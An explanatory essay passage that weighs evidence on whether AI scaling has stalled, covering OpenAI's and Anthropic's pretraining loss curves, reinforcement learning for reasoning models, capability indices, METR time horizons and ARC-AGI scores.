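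Google's experience also makes it less likely that pretraining has stalled across the industry. When the company released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, wrote that the improvement over Gemini 2.5 was as big as any the team had seen. He credited improvements in both pretraining and later training. Google has not published its training losses, so outsiders can't check his account against them.

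Better algorithms and data could also explain the break, which overlaps with gw's explanation. Suppose OpenAI's researchers found improvements steadily throughout 2024 and 2025, but no major pretraining run used them. The first successful run would then include two years of improvements, and the loss would drop suddenly even though research had never sped up. Alternatively, researchers may have made an unusually important discovery around the end of 2025. Both explanations fit a chart of loss by date equally well, but they have different implications for future progress because a backlog of improvements can be used only once.

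AI speeding up AI research is a poor explanation for the start of the decline, though some people suspect that this speedup has begun. If Spud took two years to develop, most of that work happened when AI agents were much weaker than they are now. Pachocki seems to expect the main effect later. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that he thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, with AI contributing, could come as early as 2027. AI assistance may still have helped with the models that OpenAI trained later in 2026.

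A similar argument has arisen over Anthropic. In a late 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist, who also wrote the sceptical essay on larger language models, notes that OpenAI's scores on Epoch AI's capability index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Many people attribute Anthropic's change to coding agents, but nobody had explained OpenAI's that way. nostalgebraist suggests that both companies sped up when they adopted large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic did a year later. The comment is about capability, not loss, but it gives a reason not to treat one company's sudden improvement as a change in the pace of the whole field.

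### Whether the break is a measurement artefact

Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's chart might come from how the company measured loss. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible. The 2024 change of tokenizer could explain part of the shape. It cannot have caused a break in 2026, but it could have hidden earlier progress. With 3% fewer tokens, as in the example above, the average decline before 2026 would be roughly 0.03 a year instead of 0.022. The later decline would then be about five times as fast as the earlier one, instead of seven.

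OpenAI also acknowledges that the sample of test code is small. But every model predicts the same code, so an unusually easy passage improves all the scores and is unlikely to create a difference between early and late models. The greater risk is that the sample is unrepresentative. Ord has objected that recent models train with more emphasis on code, so a test on code might exaggerate how much they have improved at prediction in general.

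The best available check on this uses models whose parameters anyone can download. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the losses of the base models behind 19 such reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He used three collections of text newer than the models' training data (web pages, code and miscellaneous material) and adjusted the results for differences between tokenizers. Models that did well on one collection tended to do well on the others, and Ivanov concludes that the choice of code matters little.

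That weakens Ord's objection but does not refute it. Losses on different kinds of text can be strongly correlated even when one falls twice as fast as another. OpenAI may also have changed its mixture of training data more abruptly than the developers of the open models did. A bias towards code could therefore explain some of the steepness. It is less likely to explain all of it, because the loss fell by 0.115 between GPT-4.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, three times as much as it fell between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5.

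### Anthropic's loss curve

Kaplan published Anthropic's losses on 4 December 2026 in reply to Pachocki. 机器之心 reports these values:

| Model | Date | Loss on Anthropic's test text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
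| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
| Unreleased internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

Anthropic's numbers are about a third of OpenAI's, but the two companies used different test data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

Anthropic's curve also has a short flat stretch. The three Sonnet models have the same loss, as one would expect if Anthropic had pretrained a model once and changed only its later training. But in the fifteen months after March 2023, Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 to 0.279, while OpenAI's fell from 0.91 to 0.904. Claude 1 was weaker than GPT-4, so part of Anthropic's improvement came from catching up with what others already knew how to do. Even so, a general failure of pretraining in 2023 or 2024 should have shown up at both companies.

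The recent acceleration is much milder at Anthropic. The loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, and by 0.043 a year, about twice as fast, from Mythos Preview to the internal model of November. Including an unreleased model makes the recent rate look faster, because a company has its internal models some time before it can release them. With released models alone, the recent rate is between 0.022 and 0.031 a year, depending on which autumn date is used for Fable 5.2. Techkoll reports that METR also finds Anthropic's acceleration less clear than OpenAI's, and that METR suggests this is partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

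This comparison favors gw's explanation. If AI assistance or some widely known discovery had transformed pretraining in early 2026, Anthropic should have benefited about as much as OpenAI. Instead, OpenAI's break was sevenfold and Anthropic's was at most twofold, which suggests that OpenAI had a problem of its own and solved it. The inference is not strong, because it rests on only two companies and a few models from each.

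### What data would decide

The most useful missing number is each model's training compute. The explanations lead to different predictions about how loss would change with compute and how it will change in the future.

| Explanation | Loss plotted against compute | What should happen next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI resumed scaling | Old and new models lie near a single curve | The decline slows once OpenAI has used its spare chips |
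| Better algorithms and data | New models lie well below the old curve | It depends on how often researchers find improvements |
| AI speeds up research | New models lie below the old curve by a growing distance | The decline keeps getting faster |
| Measurement artefact | The break shrinks on other texts, or when measured per character | The same gap between texts appears in later models |

OpenAI could separate the effect of compute from that of better methods without training another frontier model. It could train a few small models with its 2023 methods and a few with its 2026 methods, using the same amounts of compute, and measure the loss per character on several kinds of text. This would show how much efficiency had improved, though some improvements might work better at large scale. To find out whether AI had sped up the research, outsiders would also need to know when OpenAI discovered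 each improvement and how much of the work its models had done.

Loss curves may become harder to interpret. Pachocki published his partly to propose that developers agree on limits and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan objects that such limits would give companies a reason to make their losses look worse. A developer could raise the measured loss without weakening the finished model by changing how it shrinks the adjustments to the parameters at the end of pretraining, or by adding a second training objective. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produced the letter Z would have an infinite loss but could be as capable as any other.

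On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company would postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. If losses level off in 2027, critics will also need to rule out that companies slowed down on purpose before concluding that pretraining has stalled.

### Progress with modest training compute

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who worked on the 2020 scaling laws with Kaplan, wrote on X in December 2026 that people tend to overestimate how much compute the company uses to train its models. According to 机器之心's report of the post, most of the Claude models released in 2026, including models that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations each to train, and many took far less.

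This number is surprisingly small. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than five times as much compute as a model released three years earlier. If training compute had grown fourfold a year from GPT-4, as in the trend Ord cited, a frontier model in the spring of 2026 would have used about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations, at least thirteen times the level McCandlish gives. The figure also has a political use, because laws in California and New York define frontier models by a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and Anthropic has argued since June 2026 that the threshold for large developers should be 10²⁵.

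McCandlish's figure counts against the claim that pretraining has stalled. Anthropic's loss kept falling through 2026, and the company did not need enormous training runs to lower it. A developer with more chips could train a larger model with the same methods, so Anthropic had not reached the physical or financial limits on scale.

However, the figure is awkward for the case for scale, because if compute per model grew slowly while the models got much better, most of the improvement must have come from something else. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capability, and that total training compute now reflects a model's ability much less well than its loss does. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier in future without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in one run. A critic could fairly reply that this is what Sutskever meant by an age of research.

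There is still some evidence that size matters at the frontier. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 went through the later stages of training in the same batch, but Fable has the larger pretrained model and a lower loss, 0.237 against 0.243. The methods were presumably much the same for both, so the difference is a small, direct gain from scale, equal to about three and a half months of progress at Anthropic's average rate from 2023 to early 2026. Nobody outside the company knows how much compute each model used, so outsiders can't say whether the gain was as large as a scaling law would predict, or what it cost.

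The compute used in a single training run is also a poor guide to how many chips a developer needs. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies use it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that most of OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute went to experiments and other work rather than to the final training runs of released models. If better algorithms come from running many experiments, a company could keep its largest pretraining run below 10²⁶ operations and still have good reason to buy more chips.

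## Gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o3 in April 2025, OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by less than 1%, yet o3 could solve mathematics and programming problems far beyond GPT-4. Most of that improvement came from post-training and from letting the models write much more before they answered.

### How developers train a reasoning model

The developer starts with a pretrained language model and a large collection of problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known numerical answer or programming tasks with automatic tests. Each round of training then has four steps:

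1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem. It picks each token partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. A program checks the final answers and gives each attempt a score, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training procedure compares each score with the average for that problem.
4. It adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in above-average attempts more probable and those in below-average attempts less probable.

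Suppose the problem is 17 × 24, and two of eight attempts end with the correct answer, 408. If correct answers score 1 and wrong answers score 0, the average is 0.25. Subtracting that average gives each correct attempt +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The individual steps receive no scores of their own. If attempts that include a check of the result tend to be correct, training makes checking more common.

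In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its pretrained model V3 with reinforcement learning alone, using checkable problems and no human-written examples of reasoning. During training, the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to more than 70%. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although DeepSeek had set no target for their length.

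With this method, the model learns nothing from a problem if all eight attempts fail, because every score then equals the average. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will produce a success in fewer than one in a hundred rounds of eight. Reinforcement learning therefore works best when pretraining has already produced a model that sometimes succeeds.

### Two more quantities to scale

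Reinforcement-learning compute grows with the number of attempts, their length and the size of the model. For example, pretraining a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, at six operations per parameter for each token. A million reinforcement-learning attempts of 10,000 tokens each come to 10 billion tokens. Generating them takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training on them takes about six more, for a total of 8 × 10²¹ operations. That is less than 1% of the pretraining compute, so the developer could scale up reinforcement learning about 150-fold before it used as much compute as pretraining.

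DeepSeek's real costs were close to this. The company reported spending about $294,000 to turn V3 into its reasoning model R1, and V3 had cost about $6 million.

During inference, the same 100-billion-parameter model needs about 6 × 10¹³ operations to write a 300-token reply and 2 × 10¹⁵ to write 10,000 tokens of reasoning. A developer pays for training once but for inference every time someone uses the model.

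### Models with equal loss

The clearest evidence for these gains comes from models that are about equally good at predicting text. Kaplan compared pretraining loss with Anthropic's internal capability index, AECI. According to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, this index follows the method of Epoch AI's public index, the ECI, and adds results from Anthropic's own tests. The method gives each model an ability and each test a difficulty, using the values that best reproduce the models' actual scores. On Epoch AI's scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5, released fourteen months later, has 150.

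The index values below come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). As before, the losses are comparable only within a company.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140 |

OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, although the two models had almost exactly the same loss. GPT-4.5, which had a much larger pretraining run but wasn't trained as a reasoning model, scored only 10 points higher than GPT-4o. Better prediction therefore did make models more capable, as enthusiasts for scale had said, but reinforcement learning and longer reasoning added about twice as much in this period.

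The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) makes the same point about GPT-4o and o1. The 15.5-point gap between them opened entirely after pretraining. Kaplan chose these examples to argue that loss is a poor basis for limits on AI development, so an independent check is useful. Epoch AI's public index gives o1 142.7 points and o3 147.1, close to Anthropic's figures.

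The comparison does not cleanly isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because developers change many things after pretraining, including the examples of good answers that they show the model. OpenAI (2025) also used reinforcement learning to teach o3 when to search the web or run code, which could raise some scores without improving its reasoning. Other training after pretraining can also raise scores. Claude 3.6 Sonnet gained 3 points over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although neither was a reasoning model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, gained another 7 points.

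### How the gains grow with compute

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published two charts of the model's accuracy on AIME, one against reinforcement-learning compute and the other against inference compute. In both, accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, but the spacing on the axes suggests that each chart covered about a hundredfold range.

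In October 2025, Toby Ord compared how accuracy rises with inference compute and with reinforcement learning compute. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, reinforcement learning alone would need 10,000 times the compute to raise accuracy from 20% to 80%. OpenAI's chart for o3 supports this figure, showing a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase. Ord concluded that ten times more reinforcement learning compute improves accuracy only about as much as three times more inference compute.

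OpenAI described the same results more positively. For o3, it increased both training compute and the amount of reasoning by another factor of ten and still saw clear gains. It concluded that reinforcement learning follows the same "more compute = better performance" trend as pretraining. The two accounts are compatible, because a straight line on a logarithmic axis means that performance is still improving, but with diminishing returns.

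Ord's larger claim is less certain. He estimated that an improvement as big as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times more reinforcement learning. He combined the slopes on OpenAI's charts with estimates of how training compute trades off against inference compute, one of which came from programs that play the board game Hex. An error in either part could change the answer by a factor of a hundred or more. His argument about cost depends less on precise estimates. Reinforcement learning initially cost about 1% as much as pretraining, so developers could multiply it many times with little effect on the total cost. A chart from xAI suggested that by July 2025 Grok 4 had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. From that point, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would make training as a whole 5.5 times as expensive.

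Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) studied the shape of the curve directly in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours, each of which is an hour of work by one AI chip. They found that a curve with a ceiling described their results well:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*M*/*C*)ᵇ)

Here *R* is the share of attempts that succeed on problems held out of training, *R*₀ is that share before reinforcement learning, *A* is the ceiling on *R*, and *C* is the compute used. *M* is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and *b* determines how sharply the curve rises. If *b* is 1, increasing compute tenfold from *M* adds another 41% of the total possible gain, but the next tenfold increase adds only 8%.

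This law is less favorable than the straight lines on OpenAI's charts, because a company could get large gains for a while and then almost none. But the ceiling depends on the training method. Khatri and colleagues raised it with a better method, which they called ScaleRL, and raised it further by allowing longer answers. A larger pretrained model also had a higher ceiling, and it passed a smaller model's final performance using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Some saturation is unavoidable on a fixed set of problems, because a model's score can't exceed 100%, but moving on to harder problems starts a new curve.

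### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. They often test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt therefore has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

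In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better when each had one attempt. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and then overtook them. An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen:

| | Chance of solving problem A | Chance of solving problem B | Average with 1 attempt | Average with 256 attempts |
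|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2% | 2% | 2% | 99% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, and that the model could no longer find some of the rarer ones.

Wen and colleagues (2025) replied that pass@k gives credit for lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model with hundreds of attempts may reach the right one by faulty reasoning. When they counted only attempts whose reasoning also passed a check by another language model, the models trained by reinforcement learning stayed ahead. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer than usual, on a wider range of tasks. The trained model succeeded on some tasks where the starting model had failed at every attempt.

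Yue and colleagues' result is probably right for short training runs on small models, but the Nvidia result suggests that it does not hold for every run. Neither group had access to a frontier model. The distinction between gaining new abilities and using existing ones more reliably also matters less for long tasks, because a model that becomes more reliable at steps it could already do can complete tasks it usually failed before. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes the whole task 36% of the time. At 99.5% a step, it completes the task 90% of the time.

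Even if reinforcement learning only made existing abilities reliable, it would save money. A model that needs 256 attempts to find a solution uses 256 times the inference compute of one attempt, and someone still has to pick out the correct answer. Training the model to succeed on the first attempt is a one-time expense that avoids paying for the extra attempts on each new problem.

### The cost of longer reasoning

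Ord's main worry is that much of the gain from reasoning models adds to the cost of every use. He compared a model with and without reasoning training at the same answer length and found a real but modest improvement. Most of the overall improvement came from using about 30 times as many tokens. By his figures, the first reasoning models cost about 1% more to train and up to 30 times more to run at full strength. He thought the increase in running costs mattered far more, because companies were already spending more on running their models than on training them.

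This division of the credit slightly understates the contribution of reinforcement learning. Without that training, a model given 30 times as many tokens would not have used them well, so most of the gain came from the training and the longer answers together. OpenAI also found that o3 did better than o1 at the same cost and response time, which means later training had improved what a model could do with a given amount of inference.

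A stronger reply is that the price of a given level of performance falls over time. Epoch AI reported in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, an answer that costs 30 times too much becomes affordable in about 16 months. The fall was much steeper in one of Epoch AI's examples, where the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

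Falling prices resolve only part of Ord's objection. Short answers get cheaper too, so at any moment a user still pays many times more for long reasoning. People who want the best performance will keep paying for a lot of inference, because developers keep using the savings to let models work for longer. Ord is right that this changes the economics of AI, since a company can't recover the cost of inference just by finding more users. But his figures do not show that the gains will remain expensive, and a customer satisfied with last year's best performance can soon buy it for a small fraction of the price.

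### One step up or a faster pace

Capability indices suggest that progress sped up at about the time reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI found that the best models improved by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. From September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, Epoch AI measured gains of 14 points a year at the frontier and 6 for models without long reasoning. Models released in September cannot have caused a speed-up in April, but only a few models set a new record each year, so the data can't date the speed-up to within a few months.

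Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability. It used results up to a certain date to predict the next six months, then repeated the test with later dates. On three of the measures, the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models made a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Some smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the result does not prove a single break.

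Progress had not sped up on the fourth measure, which came from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model has five chances to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. The exception still fits how reinforcement learning works, because the three measures that sped up consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. Epoch AI warns that other kinds of work may not have improved as quickly.

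If nostalgebraist is right that large-scale reinforcement learning sped up OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic only in late 2025, the first acceleration happened only at OpenAI. The frontier sped up too because OpenAI's models overtook the others. On this account, each company doubled its pace only once, so the frontier is moving nowhere near four times as fast as it was at the start.

Two sets of figures fit this account less well. First, the Sonnet models gained 10 points in eight months on Anthropic's index, or 15 a year, well before Anthropic's supposed break. That rate is based on only three models, but it matches the frontier's pace when OpenAI led. Second, *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) cites a recent Anthropic trend of 29 points a year from METR's analysis of Anthropic's index, almost four times Epoch AI's rate for the period before April 2024. The two rates may not be comparable, because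 Anthropic's index includes private tests and METR's analysis includes unreleased models. dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways and saw a jump with Mythos, Anthropic's largest family of models, followed by a slope about 1.6 times as steep as before. If that is right, some of the acceleration that nostalgebraist attributes to reinforcement learning may have come from a bigger pretrained model.

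All these comparisons of speed assume that a point represents the same improvement everywhere on the scale. Under this method, a model with 149 points is probably better than one with 127, but it is less certain that the step from 127 to 137 is as large as the one from 139 to 149. The equal-loss comparison is firmer evidence than the trend break because its main conclusion depends only on which model is better.

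METR's hypothesis about output tokens could explain why the trend in the capability indices did not change in 2026 when the trend in OpenAI's loss did. METR proposed it on 5 December 2026 in a note that, according to Techkoll, it had reviewed less thoroughly than its usual research. In 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's models could have gained mainly by making better use of long answers, which would raise the index without changing the loss. If those gains slowed in 2026 just as prediction improved, the index would keep rising at the same rate. The explanation is plausible, but it requires the two changes to have happened at about the same time.

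Some people had expected progress to slow as gains from reinforcement learning faded. *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 post on LessWrong, looked at the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The doubling time of this time horizon had fallen from about seven months to about three and a half. The post attributed the faster growth to reinforcement learning, which was cheap to scale, and predicted a return to the slower rate in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large part of companies' compute. One commenter thought the slowdown had already begun after o3 for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. But METR still measured a doubling time of about 3.6 months in November 2026. The slowdown may come in 2027, or renewed progress in pretraining may have made up for weaker gains from reinforcement learning.

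### Scaling or a substitute for it

OpenAI scaled a neural network when it used about ten times as much reinforcement-learning compute for o3 as for o1, and the score on Anthropic's index rose by 6.5 points. The larger step, from GPT-4o to o1, is harder to classify because it raised the score by 15.5 points with little extra training compute. Much of that gain came from longer answers, so it was partly a result of scaling inference, but longer answers helped only because OpenAI had found a new way to train the model. Critics can fairly say that researchers needed a new idea in 2024, but not that extra compute had stopped helping, because the idea gave developers two more ways to turn compute into better results.

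Reinforcement learning took the place of better pretraining at OpenAI for about two years. According to The Rupture Brief, Kaplan thinks this could happen again and warns that companies facing a limit on pretraining would scale up reinforcement learning instead, which "may be a more dangerous path". His warning makes sense only if reinforcement learning can still produce large gains by itself.

Over the long term, pretraining and reinforcement learning depend on each other. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does occasionally, and in Khatri and colleagues' experiments a larger pretrained model had a higher ceiling. A company that stopped improving its pretraining would eventually reach that ceiling, while one that relied on pretraining alone would get results like those of GPT-4.5. Even with more chips, combining the two is limited by the need for problems whose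 answers developers can score. These are much easier to find in mathematics and programming than in most other work.

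## Whether capabilities have levelled off

If every kind of scaling had stopped working, the best AI models should by now have stopped improving at difficult work. Outsiders can check this without knowing how much compute any company used, provided they have tests on which better models still score higher than worse ones.

### What a stall would look like

If capabilities had stalled, a long run of new models would get about the same score on a suitable test, well below the maximum, while skilled people could still answer many of the questions the models got wrong. This pattern would also have to appear on several tests, because a flat score on one may only mean that developers neglected the skill it measures.

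A flat line near the maximum means something else. Researchers call a test saturated when the best models get almost everything right, and from then on even a large improvement adds only a few points. The formula behind Epoch AI's mathematics index makes this easy to see. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. In the invented example below, *a* is 1, every question on the easy test has a difficulty of 0, and every question on the hard test has a difficulty of 5.

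| Model's ability | Score on the easy test | Score on the hard test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 2 | 88% | 5% |
| 4 | 98% | 27% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 73% |

The last step adds less than 2 points to the easy score and 46 to the hard one, although the model's ability rose by the same amount at each step. Someone who saw only one set of scores might conclude that progress had stalled or that there had been a sudden breakthrough, depending on the test. Mistakes in a test's answer key can add to the confusion by keeping the highest attainable score below 100%.

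*Three years on, ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be* (Marcus, November 2025) describes an unpublished comparison of progress on three tests. Progress looked exponential on a mathematics test, and slower but steady on a task that combined privacy with understanding other people's minds. It seemed to have tailed off on SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software. But a commenter in the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) said the best SWE-bench score was already about 75% in August 2025, which left limited room for further gains. The steady progress on the second task is better evidence that some abilities improve slowly, but it doesn't show a stall either.

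### The "scaling wall" of December 2025

In *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, Shukla (2025) compared training compute with accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the general-knowledge test that Marcus used in 2024. On Shukla's curve, a model reaches 90% with about 10²⁵ operations and needs 5.6 times as many to reach 95%. Beyond 10²⁷ operations, each tenfold increase in compute adds less than one percentage point.

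Most of this flattening comes from the choice of curve. Shukla used a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that always levels off, and fixed it to two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1. Two points can't show whether a trend is bending. Shukla also tried several other kinds of curve and took their agreement at high compute as a sign that the result was robust, but the ones named in the note all level off too.

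The curve also doesn't follow the scaling law Shukla meant to base it on. The note uses 0.34 as the exponent for compute, but in the 2022 law that is the exponent for the number of parameters, and the exponent for compute is about 0.15. With Shukla's exponent, a hundredfold increase in compute would cut the reducible loss almost fivefold instead of halving it.

Even if the curve were right, it would suggest that MMLU-Pro had little left to measure, not that models had nearly stopped improving. A model at 90% can gain at most ten points, however much it improves, and going from 90% to 95% halves its mistakes. Shukla's own expectations are milder than the title, with forecasts of breakthroughs from longer reasoning, later stages of training and hybrid methods, and the view that constraints redirect progress rather than end it.

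### Time horizons

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, so its scale has no fixed maximum. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR normally averages the times of those who succeed. AI models then attempt the same tasks, most of which involve software. For each model, METR fits a curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50%. The model itself may finish such tasks much faster than a person would.

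*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the horizons of the two Claude models below, and tdo gives those of o3 and GPT-5. The latest value comes from METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 4 minutes |
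| Best model | March 2025 | about 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Best public models | November 2026 | up to 27 hours |

The doubling time has become shorter, whereas a stall would make it longer. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. Kinniment and colleagues now put it at about 110 days (3.6 months).

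The last two rows of the table can't establish a slowdown, because METR changed the test between them. Going from 12 hours to 27 in about nine months would mean a longer doubling time, almost eight months, but the new value comes from harder tasks. The original tasks had mostly taken people eight hours or less, as METR acknowledges in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so few of them challenged Opus 4.6. The 95% confidence interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If its true horizon was near the lower end, the doubling time since then has been under four months.

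Statisticians have found other weaknesses in the measure. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each tenfold increase in the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the progress of 2023 and 2024 less impressive, but not the progress since March 2025, by which time the best models had already passed that range.

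The human times are uncertain as well. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks that only a few people had tried. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because multiplying every horizon by the same factor doesn't change their growth rate. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested, those tasks would have misleadingly short human times and the measured growth rate would be wrong too.

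### Puzzles and proofs

Time horizons are measured mostly on software tasks, so a different kind of test is a useful check. The AI researcher François Chollet and his colleagues created the ARC-AGI tests, whose problems people can solve without specialist knowledge. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The paper *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025) reported a score of 3% for o3 in May 2025. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

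ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to discover the goal as well as the rules. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve all of its games and the best models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

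These jumps probably exaggerate the change in ability. Scores on both tests started near the bottom of the S-shaped curve, where progress does not show, and then rose through its steep middle. Developers also knew the format and could train their models on similar puzzles. Still, either result is hard to reconcile with a general halt. ARC-AGI-2 is now nearly saturated, so a plot of its scores in 2027 will show a plateau even if models keep improving.

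Research mathematics has no maximum score, and a model can't look up the answer to an open problem. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely fast algorithms can approximate the best solution to many optimization problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026). In November the startup Physical Superintelligence used an AI system to prove a conjecture about quantum computing that Aaronson had helped formulate, as The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). These successes are weak evidence about average performance, because nobody publishes a list of the problems the systems failed to solve. They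 do show that the best systems can now do things no model could do in 2024, but mathematics is one of the fields where reinforcement learning works best.

### Predictions and what happened

Predictions of very rapid progress have often been too early. Marcus recalls Elon Musk's guess that AI would be smarter than any one human by the end of 2025, which did not come true. Greenblatt had thought there were good arguments for a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached little more than two. The best models passed eight hours about half a year later. According to a commenter in tdo's thread, *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025, projected a time horizon of four hours at 80% reliability by the end of that year. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about one hour at that reliability.

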